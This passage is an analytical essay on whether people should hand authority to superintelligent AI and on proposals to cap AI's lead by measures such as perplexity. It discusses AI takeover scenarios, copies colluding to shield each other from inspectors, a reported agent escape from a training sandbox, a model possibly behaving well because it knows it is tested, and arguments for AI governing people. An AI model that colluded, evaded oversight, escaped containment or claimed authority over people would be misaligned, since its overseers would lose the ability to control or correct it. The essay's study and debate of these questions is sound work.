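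A machine has even more influence if it selects the options. Suppose it considers 10,000 ways to reorganise a country's hospitals and presents three to voters. It has already rejected the other 9,997, and some of its reasons will have been about values. It might have dropped every plan that closed rural hospitals, or every plan that raised taxes. People can limit this power by asking for the best plan that meets a condition they set, or by asking a rival system for its own three. If the machine understood only somewhat more than people can, they could also learn enough to notice what was missing.

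Even a vastly superior machine might lack one kind of knowledge that people have. Conitzer considers an AI system that is far ahead of us intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human. He compares it to a brilliant colour scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and doesn't know what it is like to see red. Such a machine could predict a widower's behaviour perfectly and still have to ask him what his grief is like. People would then have a lasting role in describing their experience. But that role wouldn't give them the power to decide, and a machine trained on millions of descriptions of grief might need few more.

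### If there are moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If it is true, a superintelligence might understand values better than people do, as it might other subjects, so people could not treat values as a subject reserved for them.

Conitzer thinks that moral realists can be more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence, since it would be likelier than we are to work out what is right, though it would also have to be inclined to do it. He then asks what we would say if the right thing turned out to be to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a society of lizards. If moral realism is false, no such discovery is possible, so it could not displace people's own values. But the machine would also have no true moral standard to follow when people's instructions were bad, so Conitzer expects unintended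 consequences to be harder to avoid.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should follow moral truths they would not have chosen. If you are about to drink something you don't know is poisoned, you already have a reason not to drink it, because you would refuse it if you knew. Similarly, if you would adopt an aim after thinking more deeply, you have a reason to pursue it now. On many views, moral facts describe what we would care about if we reflected ideally.

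The comparison is weaker than it looks because the drinker wants to stay alive both before and after learning about the poison, whereas moral reflection can change what a person wants. Someone who loves a particular forest may not feel corrected when told that a wiser version of themselves would rather have it cleared for something more valuable.

Whether people could judge a superintelligent machine's moral claims depends on how far its understanding exceeds theirs. People have changed their moral views after hearing arguments they could follow, for instance about slavery. If the machine understood only somewhat more than people can, it could teach them its arguments, and they could accept its conclusions or find the mistake. If it understood things people never could, they would have only its word that something they found horrible was right. They would have to weigh its record against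 their own horror, without knowing which was the better guide.

### Knowing better and being in charge

Even a machine that knew both the facts and the right values might not be entitled to give orders. The political philosopher David Estlund makes this point about human experts in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that some political decisions are better than others, whatever voters think, and that some people are better at identifying them. But he denies that this gives them the right to rule. A dietician may know what you should eat, but that gives her no right to make you eat it.

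Estlund thinks that nobody may have power over others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Rule by experts fails this test because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are and can suspect a well-educated group of unidentified biases. He thinks democracy passes without making the best possible decisions, because it only has to do better than chance and better than any other arrangement that people could all accept.

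A very large gap in competence would weaken one of those objections. People would find it hard to reasonably deny that a machine with a long record of preventing accidents and illnesses was good at preventing them. But that record would be weaker evidence of its competence on questions where people disagree about what counts as success, such as how to share wealth. People would also have more reason to suspect hidden bias, because they cannot fully describe how such a system reaches its conclusions.

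Estlund also describes a case in which someone gains authority without consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help with the wounded. The passenger refuses, but Estlund argues that he must obey anyway, because it would be wrong of him to refuse. A supporter of handover could say the same about a machine that alone could stop a spreading plague. That seems a good argument for obeying the machine during the plague, but it doesn't give the machine authority over unrelated decisions years later.

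The gap between parents and young children is the best example of a large gap that seems to bring authority. Parents can have a toddler vaccinated without the child's consent, and almost nobody objects. But their authority is temporary, and a court can take it away. If the gap between people and a superintelligence were qualitative, people would never close it, so the machine's guardianship would have no natural end. Adults with severe intellectual disabilities are a closer comparison, since their situation may be permanent. Many countries used to give a guardian power over nearly everything in such a person's life, but have since moved towards helping disabled people make as many of their own decisions as possible. A large and permanent gap evidently doesn't cancel a person's claim to a say, at least over their own life.

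Estlund's point therefore holds even when the gap is very large, but acting on it then means giving up more. Some people will think self-government is worth keeping if the machine's decisions would save a thousand more lives a year than the voters' decisions, but far fewer will think so if the difference is a hundred million.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to rule by algorithm, which he calls algocracy. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand the reasons for them, and that complex algorithms reduce people's ability to do both. Governments could resist by keeping such systems out of public decisions, but the results would be worse. They could instead adapt, perhaps by enhancing people's minds or giving people their own algorithms. Danaher doubts that either approach would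 work without sacrificing other things we value.

His worry depends on the size of the gap in a way that Estlund's does not. If people could learn the reasons topic by topic, officials could at least explain a decision to those who put in the effort. If the gap were qualitative, people might still vote, hold hearings and sign laws, but none of them could say why a law was good.

One partial answer is that people can consent to an arrangement without understanding each decision made under it. Most voters could not explain their central bank's last change in interest rates, but they can understand why the bank is independent, and their parliament can take that independence away. A superintelligence could hold limited powers on similar terms. This would require that people could tell when to end the arrangement and that the superintelligence would let them end it.

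### The case for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog, writing as a guest of the research organisation Forethought, argues that people should eventually aim for *handover*, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. His reasons are that developers can train AI systems to be more virtuous than people, whereas evolution did not select for virtue, and that the systems will be cleverer than people and fast enough to deal with a period of rapid technological change.

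He wants the machines to keep revising their moral views because he thinks every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours is probably no exception. He worries most about digital minds, which may one day vastly outnumber people and which people might mistreat on an enormous scale. He thinks advice would not be enough to prevent this, because he suspects that most people would not care much if a superintelligence told them that the suffering of wild animals was extremely important.

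His rough estimates show why he thinks so much is at stake. He compares a world run according to the correct values, a world run by a compromise among reasonable moral theories, and a world like the present one, in which nobody is aiming at any particular moral goal. He guesses that the compromise has less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that the unguided world has less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If the best world is worth 100, the unguided one is worth less than 1. Even a 2 percent chance of the best world would then be worth more than the certainty of an unguided one, as long as the other possible outcomes were not worse than worthless. But these numbers are guesses, and a handover that went wrong could be much worse than worthless.

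Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing decisions to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly scheming. They should be good at philosophy, willing to change their values, and consistent enough not to change them without reason. They should have proved themselves on smaller matters, such as running a company. Finally, they should show "immense cognitive superiority" before they take over most decisions, though they might make some important ones while they are only a bit more intelligent than people.

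The last condition makes some of the others harder to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether a system is better at philosophy than the best humans. They could probably judge that while the system was only modestly better. If it were immensely better and reached a shocking conclusion, they might be unable to tell a discovery from a mistake, just as most experts could not judge Mochizuki's proof for about six years. Testing for a long time before the gap became immense would help, but the system that passed the tests would be weaker than the one that took over.

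He answers the complaint that handover would disenfranchise people by arguing that voters already hand power to representatives, that children cannot vote, and that refusing rights to digital minds might disenfranchise far more beings. The comparison with representatives omits that voters can remove them at the next election. He requires the machines to be willing to change their minds, but not that people be able to dismiss them, and he says a full handover would eventually mean giving AI systems control of the legal system.

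He also proposes a compromise in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Most people care far more about what happens near the Earth, so he thinks both sides could get nearly everything they wanted. This closely resembles Conitzer's memoir about the sacred Ant Hill, in which the ants keep their hills and never learn what goes on elsewhere. People would at least know that the rest of the universe exists, and could bargain over it before agreeing.

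### The dispute over Anthropic

In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that executives at the leading AI companies were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions told her that some employees thought humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning was that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person.

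Mills also collected remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay, Amodei described one possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

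Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports Amodei's view that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up self-determination or legitimate government. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would not be justified even if it were more efficient. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Amodei distinguished governing from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He called handing over governance "a terrible idea" and said his view of automating tasks was mixed. He thought limits might be needed on how independently AI builds the next AI systems.

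His rivals said much the same about governance. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with" one. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control while selling products that automated just as much as his own. Axios stood by its report.

Some critics did not accept the denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders of Anthropic had been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), however, in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other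 public statements. The closest thing to an exception he found was a 2023 company slide, which he doubted had full approval.

Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction because they concern tasks. Distributing a society's resources is harder to describe as a task, although Amodei presented it as a possibility and added that the machines might derive their judgements from human values. The distinction may also get harder to maintain. If AI systems designed the drugs, ran the power grid and wrote the software that government offices depend on, ministers might govern mainly by approving the systems' proposals, even though nobody had voted to hand them that role.

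### What the size of the gap changes

Some arguments for handing decisions to machines require only that the machine do better than people, even slightly. If driverless cars caused half as many deaths as human drivers, that would be a good reason to stop driving, and building them would not take a superintelligence. Competition can also push companies to hand over decisions to systems that are not superintelligent. If one company's AI system approves contracts in a minute while a rival company waits a week for a human manager, the rival will be tempted to drop the manager even if the system's judgement is no better than hers.

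This pressure is a large part of why people in the industry expect a handover, whether or not they want one. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus". In a lecture described in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argues that people share it because a handover seems inevitable, not because they think it would be good. Mowshowitz also opposes a handover, but says that every alternative he knows of is worse or unstable, except not building superintelligence. A larger gap would strengthen the pressure, since people would give up more by refusing the machine's help.

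Objections based on consent don't depend on how far a machine's understanding exceeds ours either. The writer and scientist Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how most of humanity would get to agree to such a handover, and what democracy would mean if people no longer decided the direction of their civilisation. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that no one voted even for the attempt to build machines that replace people. Both objections would apply whether the machine was only slightly cleverer than its makers or perfectly wise, although more people might vote for a perfectly wise one.

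The moral argument for handover depends more than it first appears to on the gap between what a machine and people can understand. If the machine could teach people its moral discoveries, they could act on them while staying in charge. Bentham's Bulldog would fairly reply that people often know what is right and don't do it. But that is a case for better motives, and it would be just as strong if the machine understood no more about ethics than a good philosopher does.

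A larger gap between human and machine understanding also makes it harder for people to use the say they formally have, even if elections continue. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within twenty years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore", in finance, politics or science. Suppose a country lets a machine run its economy but keeps the legal right to take back control, and the machine starts running down the pension funds unnoticed. Trained people could find out in time to act if the gap were modest, but if it were qualitative, they might learn about it only when the pensions stopped.

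## Whether a small margin would be safe, and proposals to limit it

Noticing that a machine is draining the pension funds helps only if people still have time to act and the means to take back control. A machine could deprive them of both even if they were able to learn every idea it had.

An army from 1550 would lose a battle against a modern battalion in an afternoon, even though the gap in understanding between them is modest. The older army's soldiers have the same kind of brains as ours, and instructors could teach them to use rifles, radios and drones within a year or two, but they would not have that time before the battle.

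### Danger without superior understanding

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Because training a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. If those copies wanted to take over, they could use methods that people can understand, such as earning money, spreading to servers that people could not easily shut down, and paying or persuading people to do any physical work.

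The estimate depends heavily on how much computing power training takes. If training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations and each copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, the computing power used in training could run one copy for about 320 million years, or 320 million copies for one year. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. At the same running cost, that would be enough to run at most about 32,000 copies for a year, roughly the number of people a large company employs. The true number could be much higher, because the companies own far more computing power than one training run uses.

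AI might be dangerous even without matching people at everything. In the "special abilities" scenario, Conitzer imagines a system that is much faster than people, works on a much larger scale, or is much better at engineering. It might suddenly release an organism that kills everyone, even if it could not develop a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. This could happen by accident, on a malicious person's instructions, or because of competition. Conitzer finds this scenario more realistic than "Not much further to go". He also describes a slower danger, in which AI that only imitates people very well causes something essential in society to break down.

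These arguments show that a modest gap is not enough to make AI safe. They are less informative about how likely a disaster is, because Karnofsky's copies would have to share a hostile aim, and the system in Conitzer's example would have to get access to a laboratory or to people who would use one for it.

### Time to notice, check and correct

The argument that a modest gap would be safer is that people could learn enough to find the faults in a machine's plans, recognise warning signs, and correct the next version. They could also get help from slightly weaker AI systems that they have more reason to trust. The oversight experiments with language models offer some support for this, because the estimated success of oversight fell as the gap in ability grew. Whether these advantages would be enough to keep people safe depends on how fast the machines act, how many there are, and what they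 have access to.

A modest gap in understanding can protect people only if they finish checking a machine's plans before the harm is done. If engineers need three weeks to understand a machine's design for a chemical plant, they can catch a dangerous flaw as long as nobody builds the plant before then. People who expect a modest gap to protect us tend to assume that dangerous projects need factories, experiments or permits, which take months however clever the planner is. Those who disagree can point to attacks on computer networks, which may be over in minutes.

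People cannot check everything that a large number of copies do, but a modest gap in understanding can still help. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a system, each of which takes 100 actions a day. Ten thousand inspectors who each check 100 random actions a day will see 1 percent of the total. If a harmful project takes 200 actions, the inspectors have about an 87 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. But they also have to recognise it as harmful. If they recognise half of the harmful actions they see, their chance of catching the project is about 63 percent. If they recognise only one in twenty, it is less than 10 percent.

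AI inspectors could check all 100 million actions, but this would help only if they did not protect the systems they were inspecting. Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against people. The opposing case depends on enough copies reporting the others, or on developers being able to train separate systems that would. Copies of one model are likely to share its faults, so a separately trained inspector seems safer.

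Access to the outside world matters at least as much. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. People noticed the problem and stopped, as the hopeful side would predict, but the sandbox had failed to contain an agent that was not a superintelligence. Pausing would be much harder if hospitals and power companies already depended on the system.

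A modest gap therefore seems to offer real protection while AI systems work on slow projects with limited access. It offers much less against many fast systems that already run things people cannot do without.

### Safety methods and the gaps they assume

Conitzer doesn't think alignment researchers are simply misguided if their methods suit only a milder superintelligence. Some may reject the possibility of AI as far above us as we are above ants, while others may worry about it without having accepted what it would mean.

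One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. Similarly, reading a model's chain of thought works only if the model reasons in words people can follow. Debate between AI systems can work across a larger gap, but it still has to end in something a person can judge.

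Conitzer also considers the possibility that researchers may have in mind AI that is not superintelligent but could build something that is. They might want only to stop it from doing so, or they might hope it would help them align its successor. He expects such a system to know about as little as we do about how things look to a superintelligence, though he thinks its help could still be useful. As with any oversight in stages, a failure at one stage could undermine every later one.

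Fewer methods are meant for a gap that people could never close. Proof checking works however clever the machine is, as long as people can state the question exactly. In 2021 the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder problem, which they called eliciting latent knowledge. They imagined an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. A thief may have tampered with the cameras, so the screen might show the diamond even if it is gone. The system may know whether the diamond is there, and people need a way to get it to answer truthfully even though they can't check the answer. The three researchers considered many training methods and found a way each might fail.

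Conitzer thinks the methods that are easiest to build and test today are usually the least likely to work on a true superintelligence. He accepts that researchers may learn something by "looking where the light is". But he suggests that aligning a vastly superior machine may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. He takes the term from computer science, where the hardest problems in some classes are called complete, and points out that computer scientists often find good enough solutions to these problems even when they cannot solve them perfectly.

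### The proposal to limit AI's lead

If the available methods work only while the gap is modest, people could try to keep it modest. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

The essay's two principles are that the limits should change over time and that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, and they want every leading developer to make the same commitment. They argue that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall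 behind.

*People must remain in control of the future* says that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. But as Constantin points out, it doesn't say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, complains that the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh if outsiders decide when the safeguards are good enough, but it seems fair if each company decides for itself.

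Limiting AI's lead also requires a way to measure that lead. OpenAI favours a measure called perplexity, which it describes as its "closest approximation of model IQ".

### What perplexity measures

Language models get most of their knowledge from *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. To test a model, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next.

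Suppose the test text has three tokens, and a model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. In base 2, the negative logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, so the loss is 2. The *perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the loss, so here it is 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss would be about 1.33 and its perplexity about 2.5.

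These logarithms also equal the number of binary digits that a program using the model's predictions would ideally need to store the text. The program would need six with the first model and four with the second, so predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that a modern AI system's intelligence comes mainly from training a good compressor, and that developers' other techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

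Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that, by OpenAI's figures, the score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models. These numbers are losses, not perplexities as news reports called them, because perplexity cannot be lower than 1, even for a model that predicts every token with certainty. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, a fall in loss from 0.99 to 0.76 means perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

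Pachocki wants developers to promise not to cross shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they understand their models' behaviour better and have better tools for monitoring it. Perplexity is useful for this because it sums up a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't level off as quickly as scores on ordinary tests do, and can be measured before the later stages of training begin.

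Recent figures also give people who want a limit some reason to hurry. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. But OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own software, so the faster fall might partly reflect a greater emphasis on code in training.

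Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the figures but sees two obvious problems. Perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, and it depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes companies' scores hard to compare. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models became far more capable. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A company that agreed to stop at a loss of 0.7 would therefore not know in advance what its models could do at that level.

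Perplexity is also an odd measure of AI's lead over people, because people are bad at predicting tokens. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse than even a fairly small version of GPT-3. That model was well behind people at most intellectual work, so a model can beat people on perplexity without being more intelligent than they are.

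### Equal losses and unequal abilities

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems, write code and behave as assistants.

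He compares several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the reply.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
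| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. On Epoch AI's original index, OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though their losses were almost the same. The best models have improved by about 16.6 points a year on that index, so 22 points is roughly 16 months of progress. A rule against losses below 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. In a passage that Faisal quotes, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually shows the least it can do but not the most.

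His second objection is that companies could easily make their models' losses look worse than they are. They could, for example, change the last part of pretraining or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Neither would make the finished product less useful to customers, who don't pay for a low loss. Making a model look bad on tests of ability would be harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie.

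Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example of the same problem. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. Since the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, one Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite, however capable the model was. An inspector would notice this trick, but companies might find subtler ones.

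The third objection is that limiting pretraining could push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. If a training task rewards the wrong behaviour, intensive training can make that behaviour worse. 机器之心 gives Anthropic's scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, in four models that went through this later training at the same time. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67.

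Four models are not much evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have been behaving well for the test. Lower loss also brings a danger, because it lets models do more tasks without writing out any reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks the AI systems used as monitors will improve as well. His first objection looks stronger than his third, because the table alone shows that a limit on loss would not limit ability.

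Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies, where they could test models that the public never sees. This matters because a limit on released products would not have covered Anthropic's best internal model in November 2026, which scored 186.3, against 179.4 for its best public one.

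### How much a limit on perplexity might slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how quickly models would keep improving if their perplexity stayed the same. He collected 19 open-weight reasoning models (which anyone can download and which reason step by step before answering) released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the perplexity of the pretrained model behind each one. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its release date and that perplexity.

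At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued under a limit. The true share is plausibly between 35 and 75 percent. Over two years under a limit, the leading models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Measuring perplexity on web text instead of code made little difference, which weakens the worry about OpenAI's use of code.

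This is an estimate of how models improved when companies were free to work on every stage of training. Under a limit, they would presumably put more money and effort into the stages it did not cover, so progress would slow by less than half. Ivanov also warns that the result may not hold for the leading companies' private models. Even so, halving the rate might be worthwhile, since it would double the time people had to improve their safety methods, though it would not keep AI's lead below any particular size.

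### Other yardsticks

Governments have mostly used the amount of computation in training to decide which models to regulate. According to 机器之心, laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. Better methods let companies build more capable models with the same amount of computation, so each year a fixed threshold covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

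Another option is to limit the effort that goes into improving AI. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that would let governments or companies restrict the computing power spent on making models more capable while leaving some for safety research. This doesn't require measuring how clever a model is, but it can only slow the growth of the gap and sets no point at which to stop.

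In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) argues that people should pay at least as much attention to AI's share of model development, and to progress in monitoring, as they pay to the models' performance. The first two affect whether people could still correct a mistake, which matters more for safety than a high score does.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, instead defines superintelligence by comparison with people. An AI system qualifies if, at virtually every intellectual task, its lead over the best humans is about twice as large as the best humans' lead over typical professionals. This is closer to what Altman and Brockman want, since it measures how far a machine is from people.

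But the answer depends on how you score the task. Suppose a typical radiologist finds 70 of the 100 tumours in a set of scans and the best radiologist finds 85. A machine that beat the best radiologist by twice that margin would have to find 115, which is impossible. Counting missed tumours gives a more sensible result. The best radiologist misses half as many as the typical one (15 instead of 30), so a machine that halved the number twice more would miss about four. Chalmers raised this problem about scales of intelligence, and choosing experts as the unit doesn't remove it.

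### Why these measures miss understanding

All of these measures track performance or the resources behind it, not whether people can follow what a machine has found. A low loss means that a model predicts text well, a high capability score means that it answers test questions correctly, and Elo ratings show only who wins. A machine could gain 20 points by working faster and making fewer careless mistakes, in which case everything it produced might still be easy to explain, or it could gain them from ideas that nobody else can grasp.

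The unit in *AI 2027*, the gap between typical professionals and the best ones, comes closest to being useful here. Typical professionals can usually follow the best ones' work once somebody explains it, so a lead of one unit seems modest. But that doesn't show that people could also follow the work of a machine two units further ahead.

To measure the gap in understanding, researchers would have to watch people try to learn. They could choose 100 of a model's results at random and give a team of five specialists six months to study each one with the model's help. Each team would then have to explain its result without the model and predict what would change if one of the assumptions were false. If 90 teams succeeded with one model's results and only 60 with the next model's, the gap in understanding would have grown, regardless of how the loss had changed. The four grandmasters who studied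 AlphaZero's chess concepts took part in a small experiment of this kind, although the researchers had already removed most of the concepts that another program couldn't learn.

Such a test would take 250 person-years of expert work, and the models might change before it ended. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, so a six-month test begun with Fable 5 would still have been running when Fable 5.1 came out. A team that failed after six months might have succeeded after ten years, so the test could show that a gap was modest but could hardly prove that it was qualitative. It would also cover only the results that the machine chose to share.
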